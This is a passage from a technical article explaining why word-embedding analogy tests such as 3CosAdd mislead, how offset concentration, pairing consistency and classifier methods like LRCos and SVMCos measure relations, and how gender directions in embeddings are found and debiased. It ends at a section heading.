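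In the invented table, b is *king* and b* is *queen* at its new position. b · b* is 0.9, o_a · o_b is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, and o_a · b is zero. The total is 1.005, and about nine tenths of it comes from *queen* being close to *king*.

Fournier and colleagues computed the average size of each term for all 40 BATS relations, using the published word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Within-pair similarity was positive and large compared with the other terms. The offset term was smaller for almost every relation, but it was always positive. So the vectors contain some of the parallelism the analogy test was supposed to detect, though it contributes little to the test score.

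We can use the same algebra to find out when b* beats b. If all word vectors have length 1, the difference between their dot products with b + o_a is

(b + o_a) · (b* − b) = o_a · o_b − (1 − cos(b, b*))

The input word b therefore scores higher than the correct answer b* whenever the offset term is smaller than 1 − cos(b, b*), the cosine distance between b and b*. With the toy vectors scaled to length 1, the offset term is 0.087 and the distance from *king* to *queen* is 0.139, so *king* scores higher than *queen*.

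For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance is also half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, b* then scores higher than b only when the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. This is hard to meet because word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and two unrelated directions in such a space are usually close to a right angle. For inflections, the most parallel of the four groups, Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.30 between offsets in word2vec. That is far above the zero they found for random pairs, but well below 0.5. To be chosen as the answer, b* must also score higher than a* and every other word.

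### Are the offsets too short?

Rogers and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for why the method returns b. They suggested that a and a* are often so similar that adding the difference between them to b barely changes b. They thought this would also explain why the nearest neighbour of b is so often the correct answer for plurals. Schluter gave the same explanation for her GloVe results.

Fournier and colleagues reject it. Word pairs in the same relation have offsets of similar length, so if b* − b is long enough to get from b to b*, a* − a should be long enough too. For example, the offset from a singular to its plural may be short, but the distance from b to b* is then equally short. The 60-degree condition supports this argument, because when the offsets are equally long, only the angle between them matters.

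The offsets are also quite long. Fournier and colleagues estimated that o_a is about as long as the vector b. Measurements by Rogers and colleagues also suggest long offsets, although the researchers drew the opposite conclusion. In their word2vec data, a and a* had a cosine below 0.5 in 52% of BATS questions. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are 1 apart, so the offset was longer than either word vector in about half of the questions.

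Adding such an offset moves b a long way. If o_a were as long as b and at right angles to it, the sum would be 45 degrees from b. The sum is still nearest to b because every other word is further away. A 300-dimensional space has plenty of room for the sum to land in a region with no words.

A mismatch in length can still matter for a particular question, as it does in the toy example. After scaling, *woman* minus *man* has length 0.31 and *queen* minus *king* has length 0.53. If the first offset were as long as the second, *queen* would narrowly beat *king*, because the cosine between the offsets is 0.53 and the required minimum would be 0.5. So short offsets can explain some failures, but the evidence favours poor alignment as the main cause.

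### Is it fair to bar the input words?

One reply is that people also rule out the input words. Someone who reads *man* : *woman* :: *king* : ? won't answer *king*, because they understand that the question calls for a different word. Linzen accepts this, but argues that a rule built into the program can't count as evidence about how the words are arranged in space. I think this distinction mostly resolves the disagreement, because barring the input words is sensible when the aim is to solve analogies, but when the aim is to show that the offset leads from *king* to *queen*, it removes the cases in which the offset doesn't.

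The rule also affects what people can conclude about gender bias from an answer, because it excludes *doctor* when the analogy is *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : ?

Some methods work without barring the input words. Rogers and colleagues also tested LRCos, which trains a classifier on several example pairs to recognise the kind of word wanted, such as words for women. It then looks for a word of that kind that is close to b. Its accuracy on BATS was 44.3% with the input words barred and 44.7% with them allowed. The classifier can reject *king* because it isn't a word for a woman, even though no word is closer to *king* than itself. The sharp drop in 3CosAdd's accuracy when the input words are allowed therefore doesn't mean that the vectors lack information about the relation.

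Newer work still commonly excludes the input words. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, excluded them when comparing thirteen embeddings, including several from large language models, on BATS. Matching offset direction alone did worse than 3CosAdd for all thirteen. For word2vec, it scored 12.0%, while 3CosAdd scored 32.3%. 3CosMul beat 3CosAdd for only six of the thirteen, so its advantage in the earlier experiments was not general.

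A better defence of the 2013 result is that 3CosAdd beat Linzen's baselines in every relation. The baselines also excluded the input words, so exclusion alone can't explain the lead, and using the whole question must have helped. But the offset from one country to its capital might lead towards capital cities in general without leading to the right one. Fournier and colleagues tested this possibility with separate scores for offset concentration and pairing consistency.

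## Which relations pass, and what do better tests find?

Two of the 14 relations in the Google test set pair countries with their capitals, and they supply 5,030 of the 19,544 questions. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) point out this imbalance and attribute much of the success on the semantic questions to the country-capital questions, which make up 56.7% of them. The only results by relation that they could find were Levy and Goldberg's, where accuracy ranged from 10.5% to 99.4%.

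BATS is a more balanced test, with equal weight for each of its 40 relations. Each relation has 50 word pairs, which make 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions, or 98,000 across all relations. In some ways BATS is easier than the Google set. For the grammatical relations, it leaves out words that belong to more than one part of speech, such as *walks*, which can be a verb or a noun. It also accepts any correct answer when there are several, so a *dog* can be a *mammal* or a *canine*.

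Scores still fell sharply on BATS. Rogers and colleagues cite 75%, reported by GloVe's developers, as roughly the best published score on the Google set. The GloVe vectors that Gladkova and colleagues trained on five billion words scored 80.4% on the Google set but 28.5% on BATS.

*Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), a follow-up by the same three researchers, helps to explain the drop. Its GloVe vectors answered 79.6% of all Google questions. The score is 67.8% if each of the 14 relations counts equally, and 28.1% on BATS. So the uneven numbers of questions per relation account for about 12 of the 52 points lost, and the wider choice of relations accounts for the other 40.

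### Easy and hard relations

With the GloVe vectors that Rogers and colleagues used, 3CosAdd answered 59.5% of the inflection questions in BATS, 26.3% of the encyclopedic ones, 10.2% of the lexicographic ones and 8.2% of the derivational ones. (The body of their paper prints three of these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, but the appendix makes clear that those are proportions.)

The differences within each group are just as large. Gladkova and colleagues give scores for single relations with a count-based embedding, which they made by compressing a large table of co-occurrence statistics to 1,000 numbers per word. With a window of three words, some of the results were:

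| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | *Athens* : *Greece* | 77% |
| Regular plurals | *student* : *students* | 71% |
| Superlatives | *strong* : *strongest* | 57% |
| Two-way opposites | *up* : *down* | 33% |
| Male and female | *actor* : *actress* | 25% |
| Verb and doer | *provide* : *provider* | 2% |
| Animals and their young | *cat* : *kitten* | 2% |
| Nouns with *-less* | *life* : *lifeless* | 0% |
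| Members and groups | *player* : *team* | 0% |

The relation behind *king* and *queen* is only moderately successful here. The low scores for derivations surprised Gladkova and colleagues, since adding *-less* looks as regular as adding *-s*. But these embeddings don't use spelling, and *provider* appears in different sentences from *provide*.

No single setting was best for every relation. Widening the window from two words to four raised accuracy on capitals from 69% to 79% but lowered accuracy on the nationalities of famous people from 19% to 3%. About half of the relations kept improving as vectors grew to 1,200 numbers per word, but many others peaked at shorter lengths. The choice of relations in a test therefore affects the average accuracy and can change which of two embeddings ranks higher.

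### Distance from the answer

Much of the variation follows how close the answer b* is to the input word b. Rogers and colleagues sorted all the BATS questions by the cosine between these two words' vectors. With GloVe, 3CosAdd answered 85.5% of questions correctly when the cosine was between 0.8 and 0.9, 29.7% when it was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 4.1% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. More than 60% of the questions had a cosine below 0.5. The word2vec vectors showed the same pattern.

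This is a serious limit because every word takes part in many relations. *King* is related to *queen*, *kings*, *kingdom*, *monarch* and *crown*, which can't all be its nearest neighbour. Rogers and colleagues conclude that an analogy score mostly measures whether the kinds of words that the test's makers chose to pair happen to be close together in the embedding. They add that nobody should want a general-purpose embedding to put related words close together for every relation.

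Distance is only part of the explanation, though. In one example, the second pair was always *marry* : *remarry*, while the first pair varied among ten other verbs with and without *re-*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was therefore the same each time, but only *apply* : *reapply* gave the right answer. *Tell* : *retell* gave *betrothed*, *acquire* : *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, and *appear* : *reappear* gave *marries*. The failures were narrow, with *remarry* always scoring within 0.1 of the winning word. Still, the ten offsets must differ considerably to produce six different words.

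### Relations that no single offset can fit

Some relations can't have exactly equal offsets. Snow and sugar are both white. If *white* minus *snow* equalled *white* minus *sugar*, then *snow* and *sugar* would have the same vector. The same is true of any relation that maps many words to one, such as countries to languages (*Peru* and *Bolivia* to *Spanish*) or people to occupations. 3CosAdd also can't answer *snow* : *white* :: *sugar* : ? with *white*, however good the vectors are, because it excludes the input words.

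Questions of this kind are too rare to explain the low BATS score. In the GloVe data, only 0.6% of questions have a cosine above 0.9 between a* and b*, including those where the two are the same word. The geometric problem is more general. The pairs *snow* : *white* and *sugar* : *white* lead to two different points for *blood* : ?, and at most one of them can be exactly *red*.

Symmetric relations, such as synonymy, are even harder to represent as a single offset. *Sofa* and *couch* are synonyms in either order, but swapping them reverses the offset, so one offset can fit both orders only if it is zero. Opposites have the same problem unless the list always puts the same kind of word first, such as the favourable one. This partly explains the poor results on lexicographic relations.

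Other questions have no single right answer even for people. Rogers and colleagues give the example *trout* : *river* :: *lion* : ?, where *den*, *savanna* and *zoo* are all reasonable. BATS allows alternative answers, but its makers couldn't list every acceptable word.

### How offsets compare with human judgements

Peterson and colleagues tested whether the cosine between two offsets matches people's judgments of how similar two relations are. They took one relation from each of the ten general types in the SemEval data, chose 30 word pairs for each, and formed all 435 comparisons within each relation. They added comparisons between pairs from different relations so that people would use the whole scale. After exclusions, 665 people rated the comparisons from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar).

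The match varied greatly. It was best for people and their tools, as in *farmer* : *tractor* and *conductor* : *baton*. The cosine failed completely for three types:

- similar words, such as *car* : *auto*
- contrasting words, such as *old* : *young*
- things paired with a quality they lack, such as *harmony* : *discordant*

On geometric grounds, the first two relations are the least likely to have a consistent direction. Straight-line distance between the offsets, which reflects length as well as direction, did better on the last two types and very well on places and what they contain (*arsenal* : *weapon*). Differences in how well the raters agreed did not seem to explain the pattern.

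In another set of experiments, 486 people completed analogies in their own words. Peterson and colleagues then compared the parallelogram with a simpler rule that looks for words close to the third word of the question. The two rules often ranked a human answer differently, and when they did, the simpler rule ranked it higher 53.9% of the time with word2vec and 56.8% with GloVe. The parallelogram was slightly better at predicting the most common answer to each question, but the difference was not statistically significant.

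They also found that human judgements of relational similarity break two rules that any distance must obey. Symmetry requires the distance from A to B to equal the distance from B to A. The triangle inequality requires the distance from A to C to be no greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The psychologist Amos Tversky had argued in 1977 that judgements about single objects break such rules too. Better vectors would not remove this mismatch as long as one compares relations by the distance between offsets. This is a strong objection to the parallelogram as a theory of how people think, but it has little bearing on whether word vectors contain parallel offsets, which one can measure directly.

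### Offset concentration

Fournier and colleagues made such measurements with two scores. The first is the offset concentration score. For a relation with N word pairs, scale every offset to length 1 and call the results o₁ to o_N. The score is the average cosine over all pairs of different offsets:

OCS = (1 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ oᵢ · oⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

A score of 1 means all the offsets point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have no common direction. But a high score doesn't show that the offsets link the right words. If all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, any offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing.

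For example, suppose four words lie in a plane, with *France* at (0, 0), *China* at (0, 1), *Paris* at (3, 1) and *Beijing* at (3, 0). The offset from *France* to *Paris* is (3, 1), and the offset from *China* to *Beijing* is (3, −1). Their cosine is 0.8, which would seem to be good evidence for a capital-of direction. But the offsets for the wrong pairs, *France* to *Beijing* and *China* to *Paris*, are both (3, 0), so their cosine is 1. The shared direction leads from countries to capitals, but it matches each country with the wrong capital.

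### Pairing consistency

The pairing consistency score measures whether correct pairs have more parallel offsets than wrong ones. Fournier and colleagues keep the first words of a relation in place and shuffle the second words so that no word keeps its true partner. They compute the cosines between all the true offsets and between all the shuffled offsets. Then they measure how well a cut-off separates the two sets, using the standard area under the curve. This is the probability that a random cosine from the true set is higher than a random one from the shuffled set. The final score is the average over 50 shuffles. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means true pairs are no more parallel than shuffled ones.

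For the published word2vec vectors, the average results on BATS were:

| | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Concentration, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Pairing consistency, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

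Shuffling the pairs removes more than 60% of the concentration for inflections, so most of it depends on having the right pairs. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling removes only about 14%. Offsets from random words to the second words of these relations are even slightly more parallel than the true offsets. The concentration for these relations comes mainly from the second words lying close together.

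These figures are averages over ten relations of each type, so a single relation such as capitals may do better or worse. But they show that a model can score fairly well on encyclopedic analogies just by separating the two kinds of word and placing the right partners fairly close together. Word2vec did better on encyclopedic relations than on derivations on the usual test, but worse on pairing consistency.

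It also changes the ranking of embeddings:

| Embedding | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GloVe | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| dict2vec | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Numberbatch | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| BERT (input table) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 (input table) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

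Numberbatch has the highest pairing consistency for every type of relation, although it scored only about half as well as word2vec on inflections in the usual test. Since it also draws on other knowledge sources, its lead may not be good evidence of what text alone produces. The word2vec and GloVe scores are better evidence of that, and they show clear regularity for inflections, some for derivations, and very little for the two semantic groups.

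Pairing consistency compares cosines with one another without accounting for their size, so a high score can reflect a regularity that is real but weak. In word2vec, for example, inflections score 0.85 even though the average cosine between their offsets is only 0.3.

Fournier and colleagues also observe that relations whose word pairs are close together tend to have higher pairing consistency. They explain that when two words differ in little besides the relation, their offset contains little else. For example, *student* and *students* appear in much the same sentences, so they differ mostly in number. Although closeness inflates analogy scores, it also goes with more regular offsets.

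### Averaging the offsets

The 2013 experiments had already shown that the average offset of ten pairs gives better answers than the offset of one. A single pair can differ in ways unrelated to the relation. *Queen*, for instance, is also the name of a rock band, so *queen* minus *king* includes something about music. Drozd and colleagues therefore tried learning a relation from many pairs. Their simplest method, 3CosAvg, adds the average offset of the example pairs to the vector for the query word b and returns the nearest word.

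A formula in the appendix of Fournier and colleagues shows how much averaging can help. With N offsets scaled to length 1, the average cosine between an offset and their mean direction is

√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × OCS)

With 50 pairs and a concentration of 0.3, the formula gives 0.56, so each offset is much closer to the mean direction than to another offset. Some of this closeness is automatic because each offset is itself part of the mean. Even 50 offsets with nothing in common would give 0.14.

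The average offset from country to capital contains no information about which capital belongs to which country. The average of all the offsets a* − a equals the average of the a* vectors minus the average of the a vectors, so it stays the same if we assign the capitals to the wrong countries. When 3CosAvg returns *Paris* for *France*, the average offset only moves the result towards capitals in general. *Paris* ranks above other capitals because it is close to *France*.

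### Training a classifier

LRCos, the other method of Drozd and colleagues, separately scores whether a word belongs to the right class and how similar it is to the query word. To find the capital of *France*, it first learns to recognise capitals with logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers and turns it into a probability. The positive examples are the known capitals, and the negative examples are the countries and an equal number of random words. LRCos then multiplies each word's probability of being a capital by its cosine with *France* and returns the word with the highest product.

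The classifier is a linear readout, so what matters is how it does on words that it hasn't seen. Drozd and colleagues held out two of the 50 pairs at a time, trained on the other 48 and asked about the two. These are the percentages correct on BATS:

| Embedding and method | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 3CosAdd | 59.9 | 10.2 | 31.5 | 10.9 |
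| GloVe, 3CosAvg | 68.8 | 11.2 | 44.8 | 13.0 |
| GloVe, LRCos | 74.6 | 17.0 | 40.6 | 16.8 |
| Skip-gram, 3CosAdd | 61.0 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 9.1 |
| Skip-gram, 3CosAvg | 69.8 | 15.2 | 34.6 | 9.6 |
| Skip-gram, LRCos | 87.2 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 15.4 |

The most informative result is for derivations with skip-gram, where averaging the offsets raised accuracy by only four points but the classifier quadrupled it. Six relations between Russian noun cases gave a similar result with count-based vectors: 18.0% for 3CosAdd, 19.2% for 3CosAvg and 43.1% for LRCos. In both cases, the vectors contained information about the relation that the offset methods did not recover.

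Lexicographic relations improved least. Drozd and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers don't form a class. The second words in a list of synonym pairs (*automobile*, *cry*, *faithful*) have nothing in common, unlike words ending in *-ness*.

For people and their occupations, 3CosAdd was right only 10.6% of the time with count-based vectors. It often returned another person of the same kind instead of an occupation, since the nearest neighbours of *Bach* were *Haydn* and *Schubert*. LRCos can reject these names because they aren't occupations, and it was right 52% of the time. When LRCos was wrong, it more often chose the wrong word from the right class. Given *ask* : *asks*, it answered *realizes* for *happen*, which has the correct ending on the wrong verb. LRCos also did worse when b and b* were far apart. In the GloVe experiments of Rogers and colleagues, it correctly answered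 36.7% of questions where b and b* had a cosine between 0.3 and 0.4, three times as many as 3CosAdd, but only 1.8% where the cosine was below 0.1.

### Separating the words with a hyperplane

Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, returned to moving from b in a fixed direction, but found the direction differently. Their method, SVMCos, looks for the hyperplane (the equivalent of a flat surface in a space with many dimensions) that separates the first words of a relation from the second words with the widest gap, while tolerating some words on the wrong side. It then moves from b at right angles to the hyperplane. The step is shorter than the offsets of three quarters of the training examples. Like LRCos, SVMCos multiplies its scores by a classifier's probability.

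They compared six methods on BATS with 19 published embeddings, allowing input words as answers. SVMCos did best on all 19. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how many right answers it found and how highly it ranked them, so the scores aren't comparable with the percentages above. On the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, SVMCos scored 0.58, LRCos 0.54 and 3CosAvg 0.35. When they removed the classifiers to compare only the steps, SVMCos still scored 0.51. LRCos, which only looks for the neighbours of b without its classifier, scored 0.20.

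The step from b ended further from the right word, in straight-line distance, than b itself was. But it raised the cosine with the right word and lowered the cosine with the wrong words nearby, and these cosines determine the ranking. The direction therefore works by separating one kind of word from another.

Kennedy and colleagues also report that the average cosine between offsets was only 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the embedding, which they describe as closer to right angles than to parallel. Fournier and colleagues found higher values for word2vec, averaging about 0.17 across the four types of relation. The two results may not conflict, because Fournier's group averaged within each relation, while Kennedy's group doesn't specify whether they also compared offsets from different relations, which would lower the average.

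A single direction can perfectly separate the first words of a set of pairs from the second words, even when the cosine between the pairs' offsets is below 0.1. Suppose 50 word pairs in a 300-dimensional space each have an offset of length 1. Each offset has a component of 0.3 along one shared direction, and the rest points in a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. The cosine between any two offsets is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the first words all score about 0 along the shared direction, the second words all score about 0.3, and a cut-off of 0.15 separates the two groups without error. An analogy based on one pair would usually fail, because most of its offset is specific to that pair.

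The three methods that use many examples all rank words by combining closeness to b with a readout. With word vectors of length 1, adding a fixed vector d to b and looking for the nearest word w means ranking words by b · w + d · w. The first term is closeness to b, and the second is a linear readout with weights d. 3CosAvg takes d from the difference between the two averages and SVMCos takes it from the hyperplane, while LRCos multiplies closeness by a readout instead of adding them. Their success shows that classes such as plurals, capitals or words for women are linearly readable, and that the right member of the class is often close to b. None of them requires the offsets of individual pairs to be parallel. The best evidence here for parallel offsets is the pairing consistency of inflections and, to a lesser extent, derivations.

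## Is there a gender axis in word embeddings?

The classifiers that improved on analogies worked because words of one kind, such as words for women, tend to lie on one side of a hyperplane. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) looked for a single direction that separates female words from male ones, measured where supposedly neutral words lie along it, and tried to remove it from those words. The paper used the published word2vec vectors trained on Google News, which have 300 numbers per word. Most of its tests used 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases, with every vector scaled to length 1.

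### Building the axis from ten word pairs

They began with ten pairs: *she*/*he*, *her*/*his*, *woman*/*man*, *Mary*/*John*, *herself*/*himself*, *daughter*/*son*, *mother*/*father*, *gal*/*guy*, *girl*/*boy*, and *female*/*male*. The ten offsets are not parallel, partly because some of these words have other uses (*man* is also an exclamation and a verb) and partly because word counts from a limited amount of text are noisy.

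Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis to find what the offsets share. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They subtracted each pair's midpoint from both word vectors, which leaves two vectors pointing in opposite directions, each half as long as the offset. The first component is the line that best fits the ten offsets. If every offset were (0, 0.3, 0), as in the invented table of *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, the first component would be (0, 1, 0) and would account for all the variance. If the ten offsets were the same length and at right angles to one another, each component would account for 10%.

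In the real vectors, the first component accounted for most of the variance, far more than any other. For ten random vectors, the shares declined gradually. If all ten offsets had length 1 and the same cosine c with one another, the first component's share would be 0.1 + 0.9c, so a share above one half would require c above 0.44. The ten offsets would then be more parallel than inflection offsets in the same embedding, whose average cosine was 0.30.

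The ten pairs were a favourable choice, though, because three are forms of the same pronoun and most of the others are common words that differ in little besides gender. Random vectors are also a weak comparison. A stronger one would mismatch the pairs, as the pairing consistency score does, for example by putting *she* with *father*. Without that comparison, the result is good evidence that female words lie to one side of male words, but weaker evidence that each female word lies at the same offset from its own partner.

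A test on other words supports the first of these claims. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers, people paid for small online tasks, to list words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as *sewing*. From each list they took the 50 female and 50 male words suggested most often. They classified a word as female if it was closer to *she* than to *he*. This rule was right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The other nine pairs scored between 75% and 93%. When vectors have length 1, a word is closer to *she* than to *he* if it has a positive dot product with the offset *she* minus *he*. The offset therefore works as a linear readout, mostly on words that were not used to compute it.

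### Where occupations lie on the axis

A word's position on the axis is the dot product of its vector with a vector of length 1 along the axis. Suppose the axis is (0, 1, 0) and *nurse* has the invented vector (0.3, 0.25, 0.8). The dot product is 0.25. The length of *nurse* is 0.89, so its cosine with the axis is 0.25 / 0.89 = 0.28, which puts it on the female side.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ordered occupation words in the Google News vectors along an axis, *she* minus *he*. The occupations furthest towards *she* were *homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist*, *librarian* and *socialite*, and those furthest towards *he* were *maestro*, *skipper*, *protege*, *philosopher* and *captain*. Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The order on the axis had a correlation of 0.51 with the order from these ratings, where 1 would mean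 the same order and 0 no relation. It had a correlation of 0.81 with the order in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so it doesn't depend on one program or one collection of text.

The vector for *nurse* lies closer to female words, even though, according to Bolukbasi and colleagues, the phrase *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, presumably because people mention what they find unusual. Simply counting these phrases would give a different result because the vector depends on all the words that occur near *nurse*.

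A typical occupation's vector is nearly at right angles to the gender axis. Over 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, though Bolukbasi and colleagues considered 0.08 substantial. Individual occupations may have much larger cosines, and their positions along the axis are not random, since they agree with human ratings.

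### Neutralising and equalising

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main method for removing gender bias, hard debiasing, requires a list of words that should keep their gender. To build it, they used a dictionary to choose 218 words that are gendered by definition, then trained a linear classifier to tell such words from the rest. The classifier was about 95% accurate with both kinds of word weighted equally. They then used it to find 6,449 gendered words among the embedding's three million entries. So whether a word is gendered at all can also be read linearly from its vector, though with a different readout from the one for which gender it has.

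The method then changes the vectors in two steps:

- **Neutralise.** For each word that should be neutral, remove the part of its vector that lies along the gender axis and rescale the rest to length 1.
- **Equalise.** For each gendered pair, replace everything off the axis with the pair's average. Then give the two words equal and opposite positions on the axis, with both vectors at length 1.

Neutralising the invented *nurse* sets its second number to zero, which gives (0.3, 0, 0.8), or (0.35, 0, 0.94) after rescaling. The invented vectors for *woman*, (0.2, 0.3, 0.9), and *man*, (0.2, 0, 0.9), show why the method needs a second step. These are the cosines with *nurse* at each stage:

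| Stage | woman | man |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| After neutralising *nurse* | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| After also equalising *woman* and *man* | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Neutralising alone puts *nurse* closer to *man*, because *woman* has a component along the gender axis and *man* doesn't. Equalising scales both words' vectors to length 1, then moves *woman* to (0.21, 0.22, 0.95) and *man* to (0.21, −0.22, 0.95). Every neutral word is then equally close to both, but equalising also erases real differences in use. For example, one can *grandfather* a regulation but not *grandmother* it. Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a softer version that changes the vectors less, but it removed less of the stereotyping.

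To measure the effect, they generated word pairs whose offsets were as parallel as possible to *she* minus *he*, using only words at a distance of at most 1 from each other. Ten crowd workers judged each of the best 150 pairs. At least five workers rated 72 pairs as appropriate to gender, such as *queen* and *king*, and 29 as stereotypes, such as *sewing* and *carpentry*. Hard debiasing reduced the share of stereotypes from 19% to 6%. It did not change scores on the 8,000 grammar questions of 2013, and it changed scores on two tests of word similarity by less than half a point.

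The method partly guarantees the fall from 19% to 6%. After equalising, the offset between *she* and *he* lies exactly along the gender axis. Two neutralised words don't differ along that axis, so their offset is at right angles to *she* minus *he* and the pair can't score above zero. The test therefore can't detect gender information outside that axis.

### Gender information away from the axis

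Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also link neutral words to each other. In their vectors, *receptionist* was closer to *softball* than to *football*. They removed the gender component from the vectors for *receptionist* and *softball*, rescaled both vectors, and measured how much their dot product fell. From this, they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity. After debiasing, *receptionist* moved down the list of occupations closest to *softball*, but the researchers had no general measure of how much association remained.

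In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg provided several such measures. They tested the hard-debiased vectors and a version of GloVe that Zhao and colleagues trained in 2018 to confine gender to the last number of each vector, which users can discard. For most tests, they left out words that are gendered by definition. They labelled the remaining words as male or female by their position on the *he* minus *she* axis before debiasing, and checked whether they could still recover these labels from the debiased vectors.

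In one experiment, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters without giving it the labels. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled words and tested it on 4,000 others. This classifier can draw curved boundaries, so its success doesn't by itself show a linear readout. These are the percentages of words that fell in the right cluster or class:

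| Test | Hard debiasing: before | after | Gender-neutral GloVe: ordinary GloVe | neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier | 98.25 | 88.88 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

Gonen and Goldberg explain that removing one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. For a list of professions, they counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours were words that originally leaned male. The correlation between this count and the profession's original position on the axis was 0.747 before hard debiasing and 0.606 after.

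The invented vectors also illustrate this. Let *receptionist* be (0.4, 0.25, 0.7) and *captain* be (0.8, 0.05, 0.2). After we set the second number to zero in all three occupation vectors, *nurse* has a cosine of 0.99 with *receptionist* and 0.57 with *captain*. A cut-off on the third number still separates the two stereotypically female jobs from the stereotypically male one.

The third number might instead represent something like care or office work that correlates with gender. The most female words in the hard-debiasing test included *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male ones included *rookie* and *training camp*, so a classifier could do well by recognising topics such as clothing and sport. The experiments don't separate gender itself from these topics. This hardly matters for practical fairness, since a program that sorts job applications could learn to favour men from such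 topics alone. It matters more for understanding how embeddings represent gender, because part of what survives debiasing may be a set of related concepts rather than a second copy of gender.

### Removing directions one after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) tries to remove these correlated directions as well. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes from every vector the component that the classifier used. It repeats both steps with a new classifier each time, until linear classifiers do no better than guessing. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones.

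They labelled 7,500 male, 7,500 female and 7,500 neutral words in GloVe by their position on the *he* minus *she* axis. Before any removal, a linear classifier told the male from the female words with 100% accuracy. This was to be expected, because the labels came from position on that axis, which a linear classifier can compute exactly. After 35 rounds of removal, accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing.

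They also compared ten learned directions with ten chosen by hand, which were the offsets between the words in each pair that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. Removing the learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the hand-picked ones left it at 80.7%. So removing even ten gendered offsets leaves much of what distinguishes the two groups of words. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace.

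The 35 rounds don't show how many directions gender occupies. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiments with a method that removes only one direction, the one between the averages of the two groups. This made gender about as hard to predict linearly as the 35 rounds had, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. After this removal, the two groups have the same average, so any weighted sum of a vector's numbers also has the same average for both, which makes it hard for a linear classifier to tell them apart. Each of the 35 rounds instead removed the direction of a classifier's weights. That direction usually differs somewhat from the one between the averages, so part of the difference between the averages remains for the next classifier to find.

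The best single direction also differs from the offset between two pronouns. In the invented example, subtracting *captain* from the average of *nurse* and *receptionist* gives (−0.45, 0.2, 0.55), and only the 0.2 lies on the gender axis. Removing that axis leaves the −0.45 and 0.55 in place. The averages become equal if the whole difference is removed.

Neither approach removes all gender information. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network, which can combine the numbers nonlinearly, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original position on the axis and the gender of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. The axis is real in the sense that it predicts the gender of words that weren't used to construct it, but gender information is not confined to it. Gonen and Goldberg write that the axis measures a word's gender association but doesn't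 determine it.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether a classifier that uses the vectors depends on this information. They trained it to predict people's professions from short online biographies, each represented by the sum of its word vectors. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier recognised it correctly for men and for women. After 150 rounds of removal, the typical gap fell from 0.184 to 0.089, and overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.0%. The classifier had evidently been relying on something in the removed directions. But 150 rounds remove much besides gender, as the loss of accuracy suggests, so this is weaker evidence about a single gender axis.

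### Man, woman, doctor and nurse

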